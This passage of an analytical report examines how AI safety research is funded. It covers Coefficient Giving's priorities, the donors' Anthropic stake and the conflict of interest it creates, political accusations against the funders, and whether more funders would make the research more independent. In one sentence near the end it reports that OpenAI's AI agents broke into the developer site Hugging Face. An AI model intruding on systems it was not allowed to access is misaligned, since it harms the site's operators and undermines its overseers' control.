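In 2025, however, the three Fairness Track evaluators recommended $1.8 million, less than the minimum the fund had expected. Two of them, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, had found in their review that AI safety research covered much more than concern about catastrophe. The three Freedom Track evaluators had the same expected budget but recommended $14 million. Since Tallinn decided how far to rely on each evaluator, the difference may partly reflect his preferences.

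The fairness evaluators didn't spend all their money on present harms either. Their largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, and another $170,000 went to FAR.AI. Open Philanthropy also supports both institutes, which together got 27% of the total. The evaluators recommended $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University and $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation. Evaluators in other tracks could back fairness projects too, and applications aimed only at fairness received $3.6 million in all.

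General foundations are probably the main alternative funders of research on present harms. Humanity AI's $10 million call, which covers work and the economy, is worth more than five times what the fairness evaluators recommended. This supports Open Philanthropy's argument that others would pay for such research. But no one has published a total for it, so its funding cannot be compared with that of research on catastrophe.

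### Has the funder made public advocacy harder?

Some critics say that people in Open Philanthropy's network prefer to work with AI companies and have discouraged others from publicly campaigning against those companies. The most specific claim is that campaigners kept quiet for fear of harming Anthropic. This anecdote has circulated on web forums, attributed to a few unnamed people, and no one can check it without names or dates.

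There is better evidence that advocacy gets less money than research. Michael Dickens reviewed AI safety organisations for the think tank Rethink Priorities. In its summary of the review, Rethink Priorities estimates that work to put safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Both figures are rough, and Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the totals. Green-Lowe ran an advocacy group, and Dickens favours a moratorium on the most advanced AI.

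Funders can have good reasons for this imbalance. Campaigns can backfire, and Dickens believes some past ones did, because telling people how important AI was encouraged them to build it. He thinks warnings about its dangers are safer, and cites his earlier research finding that peaceful protests tend to increase public support. American tax law also prevents private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying.

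The main disagreement is over whether anyone knows enough yet to campaign for a particular law. Dickens argues that they do, since legislators can correct a weak law later but may have only a few years before transformative AI arrives. He also thinks further policy research is worth less if time is short, because reaching a consensus on what to do could take 10 or 20 years. Someone who shares Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about which measures would help could expect transformative AI just as soon and still prefer research.

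Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied Congress for strict laws until it closed. Open Philanthropy declined to support it, as did Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and others. These funders may not have decided independently, because one stated reason was what third parties had said about the group. The center had also made hiring mistakes.

When Habryka told Moskovitz that Open Philanthropy's staff had become more cautious, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had "a chilling effect", which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. He was relying on Habryka's account of how freely staff felt they could act, and his admission doesn't show that campaigners outside the organisation stayed silent.

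Moskovitz's more recent grants are evidence against the idea that he avoids critics of AI companies. Besides PauseAI, his money in SFF's 2026 round went to Psst.org ($205,000), which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, and to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology ($553,000). These sums are very small compared with the billion dollars that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year, and its staff didn't choose the recipients. So far, there is good reason to think that Coefficient Giving has given advocacy a low priority, but little evidence that it has obstructed anyone.

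### How to count work that never happened

Suppose 20 people would like to start conservative AI institutes. Twelve never apply because the donors' reputation has led them to believe they have no chance. The staff reject five of the other eight and recommend three, and the donors decline two of those. The public database would show one grant. A full file of applications would also show seven refusals, only two of them by the donors, but it would not show the twelve people who never applied.

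Rejected applications would therefore be the most useful record, especially if they included who declined each one and why. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish them, and applicants may not want it to. It could still publish the number of applications and refusals in each subject without naming anyone. In its governance call, it already asked applicants whether it could share their proposals with other donors, so they are used to being asked for this kind of permission.

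Founders' accounts are the only way to learn about people who never applied. They are less reliable about why an application was refused, because rejected applicants often have to guess. People with a grievance are also more likely to post about it, so interviewing founders who succeeded as well as those who failed would give a more balanced picture.

Grants by other funders show that someone wanted to do the work and that another evaluator thought it worthwhile. Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for a group, so the fund can work out what they would support with a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists these extra recommendations for other donors to consider. Anyone could compare that list with Coefficient Giving's later grants to see which groups Coefficient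 Giving eventually funded and which subjects it still did not support.

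## Do the donors' investments in AI companies affect what gets studied?

The funder's stated views explain grantees' priorities better than the donors' investments do. Open Philanthropy chose its main AI subjects years before Moskovitz and Tuna bought shares in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, and it has since invited research that could cost Anthropic money. Still, the conflict of interest is real and has grown quickly, with the shares now probably worth billions of dollars. The couple gave them to a nonprofit, but it can afford more grants when Anthropic does well.

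Critics who suspect a financial motive usually think either that the donors pay for research supporting rules Anthropic can afford and its competitors can't, or that warnings about powerful AI are good advertising for the companies that build it. If either suspicion were right, funded researchers would avoid subjects that might seriously hurt Anthropic, whatever Open Philanthropy had published about its beliefs.

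### From a grant to a stake

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the donors received no shares. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and careful analysis of future policy problems.

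Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI benefited more from the approval of a respected safety funder than from the money. That criticism is about reputation, since the donors had no investment in OpenAI to protect.

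Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). That year, the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in its $124 million first funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He also attended board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026).

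Karnofsky's personal financial interest in Anthropic may have been larger than Moskovitz's. He married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in early 2023. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. A stake of that size was worth $6.8 billion at the February 2026 valuation. Amodei has pledged to give away 80% of her wealth, which would leave about $1.4 billion of that stake.

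Karnofsky later took a job at Anthropic, where he led the 2026 revision of its safety policy. Joe Carlsmith, who had led the Open Philanthropy team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants, joined Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he would help design Claude's character. Open Philanthropy staff who might want to work at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they own no shares.

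In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to a nonprofit. Their spokesman told the Times they did this so they would not profit personally from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit.

### What the stake is worth

In a social media post on September 14, 2026, Bass (2026) claimed that the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion, the largest figure in circulation, and made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Public tax data can't confirm either claim. The latest year in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* ended in June 2024, before the transfer, with the foundation holding $7.94 billion in total assets. ProPublica's summary doesn't list individual investments, and the shares may have gone to another nonprofit.

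The $7.7 billion estimate is plausible, though. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported a new funding round. If the stake was worth $500 million at the earlier price, it would have grown to about $7.8 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic closed its first day on the stock market, November 19, at about $1.76 trillion and then fell closer to $1 trillion.

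The table applies the same method to each date. The last column assumes that Good Ventures owns the stake and that its other assets haven't changed since June 2024.

| Date | Anthropic's value | Estimated stake | Share of Good Ventures' assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 6% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $7.8 billion | 50% |
| November 19, 2026 | $1,760 billion | $14.3 billion | 64% |
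| Late November 2026 | about $1,000 billion | $8.1 billion | 51% |

These estimates are probably too high, because each sale of new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages. The $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May cut those percentages by about 7%, and other funding rounds reduced them further. The nonprofit may also have sold some of its shares. The estimated stake lost about $6 billion in value in the days after the listing, roughly what Coefficient Giving would spend on AI grants in six years at its 2026 rate.

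### Accusations and replies

The accusations began before the transfer. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through another nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that policies such as licences for advanced models would help OpenAI and Anthropic keep out competitors.

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several agencies about AI experts on loan to the Biden administration from outside organisations. He named Moskovitz and suspected the experts of shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

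On April 17, 2026, the Washington Examiner applied this argument to two people from CSET. Jason Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan under a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities. Buchanan helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor owned part of Anthropic, had provided almost all of CSET's funding.

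None of these connections shows that anyone acted for Anthropic. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. CSET was already publishing research on AI chips in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Anthropic had not yet released a product when the controls took effect in October 2022, so any benefit to the company was remote.

Buchanan replied that he had spent his career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, had followed the ethics rules, and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner had suggested that donors had influence, but it also offered another explanation, that donors often support people who already agree with them. Some critics think this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy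 debates.

Campaigners for a pause make nearly the opposite complaint. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks Coefficient Giving is too easy on Anthropic, and has accused it of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. Bass argued that Anthropic's rising value pays for ever louder warnings, which create demand for regulation and for outside evaluators such as METR. If funding warnings and refusing to fund them both count as serving Anthropic, no pattern of grants could disprove the accusation.

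Three days after Bass's post, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner. Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism as a whole that month. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) described such attacks as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to laws. The officials' attacks were about ideology and add no evidence about the donors' investments.

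Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, relied mostly on people's former jobs, funders and political donations. The article, published by the student paper Stanford Review on October 29, was partly about an open letter, which Guidelight had helped to organise, in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Wang noted that Guidelight co-founder Steven Adler had given money to a political group that Anthropic also supported indirectly. The donation was evidently a poor guide to Adler's opinion of Anthropic, since a month later he told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

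On the day of the listing, Moskovitz also said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Someone who mainly wanted a higher share price would be unlikely to say this, but Moskovitz had already given the shares away, so the statement cost him no money personally. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said of companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

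### Does financial interest predict the grants?

For the financial explanation to be right, the donors or staff must have had a strong enough interest in Anthropic to care about its profits, and must have chosen or steered grants with those profits in mind. The resulting research should also suit Anthropic in ways one would not expect from the funder's stated views.

The donors' personal financial motive was weak even before the transfer. A $500 million stake was about 5% of Moskovitz's wealth, which Transformer puts at roughly $10 billion. According to Coefficient Giving's announcement of its new name, he and Tuna had also committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, so most of any profit would eventually have gone to charity. Karnofsky's family had more to gain, and for a while he had much more say over grants than an ordinary employee.

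There is no public evidence that anyone chose a grant in order to help Anthropic. Moskovitz cut some areas of grantmaking in 2024, but the reasons he gave were unrelated to Anthropic. Internal messages could show otherwise, but none have become public.

The timing fits Open Philanthropy's stated views better than it fits the donors' investments. Open Philanthropy put worst-case risks first in 2016, and it funded GovAI's founder in 2017 and CSET in 2019. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic can't have caused choices he made before the company existed. Its influence is harder to judge after that. Between 2021 and 2025, Open Philanthropy became more favourable to regulation and began to stress democracies' lead in AI, and both changes could suit Anthropic. If the investment helped produce these views, they aren't an independent explanation for the funder's priorities. But many people with no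 stake in Anthropic changed their minds in the same direction after ChatGPT was released.

Comparing policies one by one is more useful. The funder invited work on some of the subjects below or funded groups that studied them. Others received little support.

| Subject | Effect on Anthropic | Suits its finances? | Fits the funder's stated views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Hold back Chinese competitors | Yes | Yes in 2025, only partly in 2019 |
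| If-then commitments | Let it keep building until tests show a danger | Yes | Yes |
| Little work on discrimination and working conditions | Less pressure for rules on everyday uses | Yes | Yes |
| Little support for pause campaigns | Less pressure to stop | Yes | Yes |
| Safety laws for large developers | Costs that small competitors avoid | Probably not | Yes by 2025 |
| Legal research on liability and antitrust | Possible lawsuits and limits on growth | No | Yes, where catastrophe is involved |
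| Defence of state AI laws | More sets of rules to follow | No | Mostly |

The first four subjects fit both explanations, so they can't settle the question. For example, limiting research on discrimination might spare Anthropic some regulation, but Open Philanthropy had ranked such harms below catastrophes five years before Anthropic was founded. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Tuna thought bias and job disruption deserved attention, though the organisation would keep most of its AI work on the biggest risks.

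If-then commitments are the most suspicious of the four because Karnofsky helped develop them while married to one of Anthropic's founders. In 2026, while working at Anthropic, he argued for measures that help companies reduce risk but "don't slow them down". But his long-held expectation of gradual progress could explain his support just as well.

The two explanations differ on the last three subjects, where the evidence favours the stated views. The evidence on liability is modest. Coefficient Giving invited work on liability and antitrust in its 2026 governance call, but its only known grant to LawAI was small. Still, a funder trying to protect Anthropic would have had little reason to invite work on either subject.

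Safety laws are more complicated, because a company can benefit from a rule that costs it money. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. This is the usual argument that regulation protects established companies, but it is less convincing for laws like California's SB 53, which put their main duties on the largest developers and leave smaller ones mostly alone. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, perhaps because it already followed many of the required practices and the law would make OpenAI and others follow them too.

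In 2025, CSET researchers objected to a federal ban on state AI laws. Anthropic also opposed the ban, but its own draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden a good deal of state law. Because of this, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Mowshowitz writes often about AI safety and admires parts of Anthropic's record, so people who sympathize with the company's aims don't always support its bills.

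Open Philanthropy continued to fund RAND after its reassuring study of biological attacks, and gave its top essay prizes to sceptics. Both decisions count against the idea that researchers produce alarming findings to get funding.

A slowdown doesn't cleanly separate the explanations, because it would probably reduce Anthropic's sales but might also stop others from catching up. Dario Amodei told CNBC that his company could drive at 200 miles an hour and was choosing something like 90 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). A company that has already slowed down has a reason to want its competitors to do the same.

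### Why the transfer left a conflict

Moskovitz and Tuna gave the shares to a nonprofit, so they can't spend the proceeds on themselves, but the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's share price rises. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, made the same point about the donations that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised, the size of which depends on the share price.

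Suppose a foundation has $16 billion, half of it in Anthropic shares, and gives away 5% a year, about the minimum that American law requires of private foundations. Its grants come to $800 million a year. If a strict new law halved the value of the shares, the foundation would have $12 billion and its annual grants would fall to $600 million. A grantee receiving $6 million a year would lose $1.5 million if the foundation cut every grant by the same percentage.

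That gives the grantee little reason to avoid recommending the law, because one report seldom decides whether a law passes. If the report raised the chance by one percentage point, the grantee's expected loss would be $15,000 a year, less than many workshops cost. The foundation's expected loss would be 1% of $4 billion, or $40 million. The funder therefore has a much stronger reason than any single grantee to worry about the share price. A grantee would lose more if the funder took offence and ended its grant.

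The nonprofit could remove most of this conflict by selling the shares and buying a wide range of other investments, though early investors usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. A sale would also help show whether the shares had affected Coefficient Giving's grants. If it then became noticeably more willing to fund research into liability or a slowdown, the shares might have been holding it back, but if its grants stayed much the same, the shares probably hadn't been.

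Grantees' own rules mostly don't address donors' investments in AI companies. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down other donations to stay impartial. That rule doesn't cover a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. METR and other grantees could extend their rules to cover donors with large holdings in the companies the grantees study. But a grantee can't easily tell whether its money depends on Anthropic's share price as long as the couple's spokesman won't name the nonprofit.

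## Would more funders make the research more independent?

More funders would make the research more independent only if they judged it differently from current funders, and many of the new ones may not. Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy is likely to fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, and far more money from other donors may follow. But much of that money depends on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the new donors often hire or consult people from the same small group. Changing who evaluates proposals or how long grants last could help as much as finding new donors.

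### The money now arriving

Longview mainly designs giving plans and recommends grants for wealthy donors, though it also runs its own funds. Macroscopic focuses on the misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of those systems. The two gave a combined $90 million in 2025 and expect to give much more in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation is much richer. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that it holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, but that sum also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. According to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation's AI resilience programme has four subjects: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects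 on young people. A think tank that studies treaties or liability law would not obviously fit any of them.

Anthropic's wealth could reach charities through its founders, its staff and the company's matching of staff donations. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. About half of the staff take part in the matching programme, which matched early employees' donations three to one. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

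Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, and lets the board add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic plans to keep its AI safety research inside the company and has given help for workers as an example of what the fund might pay for, so outside safety researchers may get little from it.

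### What the projections assume

In September 2026, Berger told Semafor that American philanthropy could gain "$40-ish billion" a year if both companies listed on the stock market. He was rounding up an estimate of $37 billion from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, who works at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added three sums:

- **The OpenAI Foundation:** 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
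- **Anthropic's founders:** 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion, or about $90 billion.
- **Anthropic's employees:** about $60 billion in charitable accounts, based on another writer's estimate from when the company was worth much less.

That makes $370 billion, and Ransohoff assumed that donors would spend 10% of it each year. If the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, they would spend about $100 billion a year.

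The 13% figure for the founders' stake in Anthropic now looks too high. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Pollard reported, a pledge of $112 billion implies that they own about 9%. Correcting this would take more than $20 billion off Ransohoff's total, but adding Anthropic's new fund, which she could not have included in May, would more than make up the difference.

The 10% spending rate is less certain. Ransohoff chose it because foundations typically pay out 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. Geneva Global, a consultancy that advises donors, predicts in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* that rates will be closer to the low end of these figures than the high end. At 5%, the $37 billion would be $18.5 billion. All these figures cover every cause, from malaria to farm animals, so they are little help in estimating funding for AI safety.

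In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) tried to isolate the AI safety money with a model of only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In its central scenario, annual funding rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the model assumes both will have cash to give, and stays level until 2035. The model also assumes that the field could use only $920 million well in 2028, and that this capacity would not match the available funding until 2033.

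The jump is exaggerated because the model's starting point is too low. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than twice as much to AI in 2026 as the model's figure for the whole field in 2027. Still, $6.84 billion would be nearly four times what Manifund expects from all the main funders in 2026, and even a quarter of it would change the field.

Whether this money would make funding less concentrated depends on how the founders give it. The table shows the Herfindahl index for the model's central scenario, assuming Coefficient Giving still gives $1 billion a year and excluding smaller funders. The index was about 5,400 for 2025 and 3,300 for 2026.

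| How Anthropic's founders give | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|
| Separately, in seven equal parts | 2,100 |
| Together, through an organisation of their own | 4,000 |
| Together, on Coefficient Giving's advice | 5,200 |

On the last assumption, the field would have several times as much money and be almost as concentrated as it was in 2025. This is a realistic possibility, since Semafor described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. But Berger said in July that there was plenty of room for others and that he did not foresee "an overwhelmingly dominant role" for his organisation.

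### Shared advice and shared wealth

Coefficient Giving offers donors who give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety a set of recommended grants every quarter or year, and help judging other opportunities. It already advises more than 20 such donors. A grantee supported by five of them would list five funders, but the same few grantmakers might have recommended all five gifts.

Outside donors who follow Open Philanthropy's recommendations have probably had a limited effect on AI research so far. They gave more than $300 million in the two years before the organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of it went to global health. Coefficient Giving also refers donors to Longview and AISTOF, which make their own recommendations, and has said it wants other funders to correct its "blind spots".

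Staff also carry ideas between funders. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's medical programme, oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. Berger told Semafor that the two organisations share notes and choose many of the same subjects, including AI resilience. They may have chosen the same subjects because those are the most important. But having two funders to apply to would not help a researcher whose subject both had overlooked.

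The new donors' fortunes are also linked. If Anthropic's shares fell by 40%, its founders, its employees, its fund and the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake would all have less to give. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". One of her examples was Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI investigate how its AI agents had broken into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

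### How many independent voices?

Statisticians have a simple way to adjust the number of judges for how much they agree. Suppose that each of n funders estimates how valuable a proposal is, and that their errors are equally large on average. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates divides the variance (the average squared error) by n. If the funders tend to make the same mistakes, averaging helps less. With an average correlation of r between their judgments, the group is only as accurate as this number of independent funders:

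effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five funders with r = 0.7, the effective number is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3. The table gives other cases.

| Average correlation | 2 funders | 5 funders | 20 funders | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the correlation between funders is 0.7, going from five funders to 20 adds the equivalent of only 0.1 of an independent funder. Two funders with a correlation of 0.4 provide at least as much independence as any number with a correlation of 0.7.

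The formula weights all funders equally, but budgets in this field are far from equal. Replacing 1/n with H, the Herfindahl index divided by 10,000, accounts for this and makes the effective number 1 / (H + r(1 − H)). With r at 0.7, the fall in concentration between 2025 and 2026 raises the effective number only from 1.16 to 1.25. Lowering r to 0.4 at the 2026 level of concentration would raise it to about 1.7.

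A researcher needs only one funder to say yes, so the chance that every funder refuses matters more to them than the funders' average judgment. Suppose each of five funders has a 50% chance of turning down a good but unusual proposal. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. If they make one shared decision 70% of the time and decide independently otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.7, the chance is 36%.

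Nobody has measured r for AI safety funders, and 0.7 is only an illustration. Funders could measure r by scoring the same 100 applications without seeing one another's scores. They would also have to separate shared mistakes from shared good judgment, since competent funders will agree about a very good proposal. One way is to compare the scores with how the projects turned out a few years later.

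### Remedies that have been tried

An institute can cap the share of its income that comes from one source, though several that rely on Coefficient Giving have chosen to grow instead. A cap also doesn't prevent dependence on one group of grantmakers, because that group can advise several donors. An institute could stay under its cap with 45% of its income from Good Ventures and 45% from donors whom Coefficient Giving advises, even though the same grantmakers recommended 90% of its funding. A better rule would group donors by who recommended their gifts, which institutes could learn by asking the donors.

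Caps also help by giving other donors more influence. If a grantee takes no more than half its income from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures, so the other donor in effect directs two dollars. Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches for the same reason, but it hasn't published how many grantees found new donors or kept them after the match ended. SFF also uses matching pledges. Matching gives outside donors more influence over how much an institute receives, but the matching funder still decides which institutes qualify.

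SFF's use of several evaluators has the clearest results. The evaluators directed Moskovitz's money to Lightcone, which Good Ventures had ruled out funding, so changing who chose the grants changed where the same donor's money went. But Tallinn still decides how much weight each evaluator gets. Other large donors could copy the method without finding new funders.

Regranting shifts more of the decision away from the donor, who gives a budget to someone else to make the grants. Manifund's regrantors can approve small projects within days, but Manifund gave only $6 million in 2025, about 1.5% of what Coefficient Giving gave. When Coefficient Giving picks the regrantor, as it did with BlueDot, it still influences the grants indirectly.

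Long, unrestricted grants protect researchers from having to please a funder every year. With long grants from Open Philanthropy, CSET was free to question the importance of computing power and to write a great deal about competition with China. CSET is only one case, and its director had an unusually strong reputation with the funder. But it suggests that a secure institute with one main donor can be more independent than an insecure one with five. The drawback is that a funder can't quickly stop paying for poor work.

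Paying critics is the cheapest remedy. The prizes in Open Philanthropy's essay contest cost less than 0.1% of its public AI grants in 2025, and they drew serious arguments against its forecasts. Its AI spending has grown enormously since the contest, so the sceptics evidently didn't persuade it to spend less, though they may have affected which projects it chose. A contest in which outsiders set the question would test more of Open Philanthropy's assumptions.

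### Would the new money be worse?

Money from AI companies may slant research more than money from a foundation with strong opinions. If a grantee's finding lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $2.2 billion, nearly 17 times the $130 million in resilience grants it was finalising in June. The foundation also plans to support independent tests of AI models, presumably including OpenAI's. Anthropic's fund will be a company that Anthropic owns outright, with no minimum payout and no public tax return. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, says in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that under this arrangement "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

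In medicine, company sponsorship has been associated with results more favourable to the sponsor. The nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares has a weaker version of the same conflict of interest. Contracts can reduce the risk of bias. When OpenAI pledged $2 million in November for research on children's safety, the research teams kept control of their conclusions and agreed to publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These terms protect researchers' conclusions, but the company still chooses the subject.

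Donors who avoid shared advice may also choose badly. Suppose five donors work alone and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. A shared adviser would halve the variance of each donor's errors but raise the correlation to 0.7. Relative to the variance of a single unadvised donor's errors, the variance of the group's average judgment would be 0.36 without the adviser and 0.38 with one, so the advice would not help them as a group. For two donors the figures are 0.60 and 0.43, so the advice would help. Shared expertise is therefore most useful when a field has few funders, and the correlation it adds does more harm as their number grows.

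With more funders, grantees would spend more time applying for grants. To raise $6 million, an institute would need about 15 grants of SFF's average size, or well over 100 of the size typical on Manifund. If each application took 40 hours and one in three succeeded, 15 grants would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person. This would be hardest on small institutes, which also most need a second funder. A common application form would remove much of the repetition, but each funder would need to score the proposals before seeing the others' opinions to keep its judgment independent.
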